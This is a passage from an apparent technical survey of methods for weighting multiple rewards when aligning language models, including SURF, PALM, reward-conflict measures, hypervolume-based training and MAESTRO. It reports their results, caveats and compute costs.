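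With GRPO, this method reached an accuracy of 0.836 with 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.980. The fixed weights in the same comparison did no better on accuracy and used at least 831 tokens. However, Lu and colleagues had left out the KL penalty, effectively switched off PPO-style clipping and changed the learning-rate schedule. In their earlier comparison, fixed efficiency-focused weights did almost as well, with an accuracy of 0.837, 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.970. Some of the method's advantage may therefore come from training settings that worked poorly for fixed weights.

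The gradient rule also favours objectives that training can still change, which may not be the ones users care about. Doubling the scale of a reward doubles its gradient, so a developer who uses this rule implicitly sets the weights through the reward scales, even without choosing those scales carefully.

### Spacing models evenly along the front

Evenly spaced weights can produce very unevenly spaced models. In the first section's risky-question example, nearly all of the change happened between weights of 0.5 and 0.8, so most models trained outside that range would be near copies. Jiang and colleagues correct for this with SURF, which adjusts the weights during training.

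1. Train one model at each of several evenly spaced weights for a short time.
2. Measure the distance between the average scores of neighbouring models, and add up these distances along the front.
3. Interpolate to estimate the share of the total distance that lies below each weight.
4. Move the weights so that the models should be equal distances apart. To reduce the effect of noise, mix the new estimate with the old one.
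5. Continue training each model at its new weight, and repeat from step 2.

Suppose three models have weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the distances between neighbours are 1 and 3. The halfway point is at distance 2, a third of the way along the second gap. With linear interpolation, the middle weight should move to about 0.67.

In the Reddit summarisation test, Jiang and colleagues trained six models for summary quality and faithfulness, all starting from a model trained with equal weights. The models with evenly spaced weights trained for 12 epochs each. SURF started from their five-epoch checkpoints, kept the two end models, and adjusted the four middle weights seven times over the remaining epochs.

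The coefficient of variation of the gaps, which is zero when the gaps are equal, fell from 0.65 to 0.30, and hypervolume was 7% higher. If the ten evaluation batches were independent for the two methods, the improvement is about five standard errors for spacing and about two for hypervolume. The evaluation prompts came from the training split, and each method had one set of trained models, so these results don't measure how the methods would compare on new prompts or with another seed.

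Evenly spaced models can still have a low hypervolume. In a simulated treasure hunt that trades speed against the value of the treasure, Jiang and colleagues found that Rewarded Soups spaced its models almost perfectly, with a coefficient of 0.009. Its hypervolume was still 20% below SURF's because its models lay along a worse front.

SURF needs no reference point, and it computes distances from rewards logged during training, so it needs no validation set to choose the weights. However, the distances depend on the units of the rewards. Even spacing suits users only if they care equally about every part of the front, but a developer can specify other positions. So far the method handles only two objectives. The same correction might work well for merged models, because changing a preference weight then requires only a new merge and new answers.

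### Keeping a few models for every weight

Kim and colleagues look for a small set of models that contains a nearly optimal one for every possible preference weight. A model is nearly optimal for a weight if its weighted reward is at least 1 − ε times the highest attainable, minus a fixed allowance δ. Their algorithm, PALM, starts with a grid of weights, trains models only where necessary, and then removes any model made redundant by the others.

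PALM can skip training at some weights because the highest attainable weighted reward, plotted against w, never rises above the straight line between its values at two trained weights. That line is an upper limit for the weights in between. For the invented models from the first section, if we ignore the KL penalty, training on one reward at a time gives A, with scores (1, 9), and D, with scores (9, 1). At w = 0.5 the limit is 9, but A and D both have a weighted sum of only 5, so PALM trains a model there and gets C, with scores (7, 4) and a weighted sum of 5.5. This lowers the limit at every weight between those used for A and D. A, C or D is now within 8% of the limit at every weight, so a developer who accepts a 10% loss can stop after three runs.

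| Task | Rewards | Weights in the grid | Models obtained | Models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 2 | 13 | 6 to 13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11 or 12 | 5 |

The saving is large for HelpSteer but small for the mathematics problems, where the algorithm still trained models at 80% of the grid weights on average. For the safety and assistant tasks, Kim and colleagues obtained each model by blending the outputs of existing models, which requires no training.

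For the same number of models kept, PALM generally had a smaller worst-case loss than evenly spaced or random weights. This comparison favours PALM, since the other two approaches train only the models they keep. Kim and colleagues also applied PALM's search and pruning to an evenly spaced grid, with a similar amount of training, and generally got worse results than PALM. The four HelpSteer rewards came from a set of 19, and the models covered preferences over all 19 with only a moderate additional loss.

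PALM needs no reference point, but it still needs prompts on which to score each model, and its guarantee covers only users whose preferences fit a weighted sum. Kim and colleagues also suggest that a developer who wants a single model can have people test the three to six models in the set and choose the one they prefer, instead of guessing a weight.

### Checking whether the rewards conflict

The choice of weight matters less if training can improve both rewards at every weight. Tsoi and Dönmez tested two ways to predict this before training. One is the conflict rate, the share of labelled answer pairs for which the two objectives favour different answers. The other is the score correlation, which measures whether answers from the starting model that score well on one objective also score well on the other.

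They trained models on helpfulness and one other objective with MODPO, which learns from preference pairs without reinforcement learning. The first five rows below use HelpSteer, which people rated, and the last three use UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated.

| Other objective | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.98 | 0.03 | All |
| Coherence | 0.91 | 0.07 | All |
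| Complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | Two of five |
| Longer answers | −0.16 | 0.23 | Only 0.9 |
| Shorter answers | 0.16 | 0.77 | None |
| Honesty | 0.85 | 0.18 | None |
| Instruction-following | 0.88 | 0.16 | None |
| Truthfulness | 0.81 | 0.19 | None |

The measurements worked well for HelpSteer and failed for UltraFeedback. Many of the UltraFeedback models wrote long, repetitive answers, some averaging about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with limits on repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The apparent conflict therefore came at least partly from how the models generated text, so a developer who searched over weights would have been addressing the wrong problem.

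For rewards that do conflict, Tsoi and Dönmez tested how well existing models can replace one trained at a new weight. They trained six models for helpfulness and harmlessness, at weights 0.2 apart, and five more at the midpoints for comparison. Merging the two neighbouring models gave average errors of 1.11 on the helpfulness score and 1.18 on the harmlessness score, compared with 1.06 and 2.32 for using the nearest model. The midpoints are the hardest case for using the nearest model, because they are the weights farthest from those of the original six models.

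Merging scored well below direct training on helpfulness at a weight of 0.9. Tsoi and Dönmez recommend training directly when the exact behaviour matters. They leave it to the people affected to decide which trade-offs to offer.

### Training on hypervolume itself

Hypervolume can also be the training objective. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, trained five policies together so that their joint hypervolume would be as large as possible. For two policies with scores (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), this is

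a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − min(a₁, a₂) min(b₁, b₂).

The first two terms reward good policies, and the last penalises overlap between them. The five policies differ only in the final layer, so together they take up little more space than one model.

Each score is the log-probability that a policy gives to existing answers, weighted by how well those answers do on one objective, rather than an average reward for new answers. Mukherjee and colleagues convert each score to a number between 0 and 1 by adding a constant z, dividing by z and setting negative results to zero. They measure hypervolume from (0, 0), which corresponds to a weighted log-probability of −z on each objective, so choosing z amounts to choosing a reference point.

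They report better fronts than Rewards-in-Context with OPT models, which were already old in 2024. The exact hypervolume formula adds and subtracts overlaps for every subset of policies, which means 31 terms for five policies and 2,047 for eleven. Estimating the scores from small batches also adds error. With two objectives and five policies, it takes about 26,500 examples per batch to bring their 95% bound on the hypervolume error down to 0.1, though the actual error is probably much smaller.

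*Multi-Objective Generative Optimization via Expected Hypervolume Fine-Tuning*, published in November 2026, describes a method for training a single model to produce varied outputs. The method maximizes the expected hypervolume of n samples from the model, minus a KL penalty. The reward for a sample is n times the hypervolume it adds, on average, to n − 1 other samples from the current model. If the other samples all score (0.9, 0.3) and the reference point is (0, 0), a sample that scores (0.3, 0.9) adds 0.18, while another at (0.9, 0.3) adds nothing. The algorithm recalculates these rewards as the model changes.

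The experiments used models that design peptides and small molecules. For three peptide targets with five objectives each, the hypervolume of 100 samples was 26% to 52% larger than with the best competing method. For two small-molecule tasks, it was 2% and 15% larger. These figures are averages over three training runs, and the training epoch was also chosen by hypervolume.

This approach suits a chemist who will examine a hundred designs and keep a few, but it is less suitable for a chatbot because each user normally sees one answer. A language model trained this way might answer a risky question in full on one occasion and refuse it on the next, since the two answers together cover more area than either alone. Users could not control which answer they got. With n = 1, the objective does not reward variety and becomes the expected product of each answer's gains, much like the reward Song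 and colleagues used for summaries.

### Training on the preferences a model serves worst

Lee and colleagues train one model that takes the preference weights in its prompt, in the form "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". In October 2026 they introduced MAESTRO, a method for choosing which weights to train on. It draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random numbers that sum to one. Before each PPO update, MAESTRO samples eight prompts and shifts the distribution towards the weights with the lowest weighted scores. The model then trains on weights from the new distribution.

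A fixed distribution may work for one pair of rewards and fail for another. Lee and colleagues tried three fixed distributions. The one concentrated around equal weights was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs.

The comparison with Bone Soups on the BeaverTails dataset gives averages over five seeds.

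| Rewards | Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product | Worst-served preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, helpfulness | Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 |
| | MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| Humour, helpfulness | Bone Soups | 6.98 | 1.23 | 0.67 |
| | MAESTRO | 8.87 | 1.51 | 1.08 |

MAESTRO also stayed ahead on harmlessness and helpfulness when Lee and colleagues scored the same answers with reward models not used in training. Its advantage mostly disappeared on the summary task discussed earlier.

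Lee and colleagues ran Bone Soups with β = 0.7 instead of searching for the best value. They also left out the final step, which moves merged models away from the starting model, because the released code tunes it on validation data that overlaps with the training set. The full method might do better. In Xie and colleagues' question-answering results, using the best β instead of 0.7 would have raised hypervolume by at most 11%. MAESTRO leads Bone Soups by 12% and 27% in Lee and colleagues' experiments. These percentages come from different tasks and reference points, so they are only roughly comparable, but a better β alone might not close the gap.

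MAESTRO needs no validation set or reference point during training, but it assumes that the weights with the lowest scores should get the most training, even if no real user holds those preferences. A low weighted score may also be the best attainable for that weight, as in the toy problem, and extra training on it would then gain little.

### Costs and the choices left to people

The table compares the training in the published experiments. "No" under validation means that the method can set its weights without a separate set of prompts, but the finished models still need testing.

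| Method | Training | Validation prompts | Reference point | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over β, two rewards | Six short runs, two of them continued | Once | Yes | Which results are too poor to count |
| Hypervolume factor | One run per set of weights | After every step | Yes | The preference weights and the reference point |
| Gradient-based weights | One run | No | No | The scale of each reward |
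| SURF | Six runs, one per model | No | No | Where on the front to place the models |
| PALM, HelpSteer | 11 or 12 runs to keep five models | To score each model | No | How much loss to accept, and which model to use |
| Merging neighbours | Six runs to cover five more weights | No | No | Which trade-offs to offer |
| Joint training of five policies | One run | No | Yes | Which policy to use |
| Expected hypervolume fine-tuning | One model, in repeated rounds | To choose the epoch | Yes | Which results are too poor to count |
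| MAESTRO | One run | No | No | Whether rare preferences deserve equal protection |

Only Lee and colleagues measured the compute used by several methods on the same task and hardware. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO took 9 GPU-hours, Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups about 19 each, and Rewards-in-Context and Panacea about 20 each. MAESTRO used about as much compute as one base model in a soup, and a soup for two rewards needs two base models.

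The figure for Bone Soups doesn't include a search over β. Training three candidates for 20% of the planned steps each would add about 7.5 GPU-hours if the developer continued the winning run, and about 11 if they restarted it. On this task, choosing β would therefore take roughly as many GPU-hours as training MAESTRO from start to finish.
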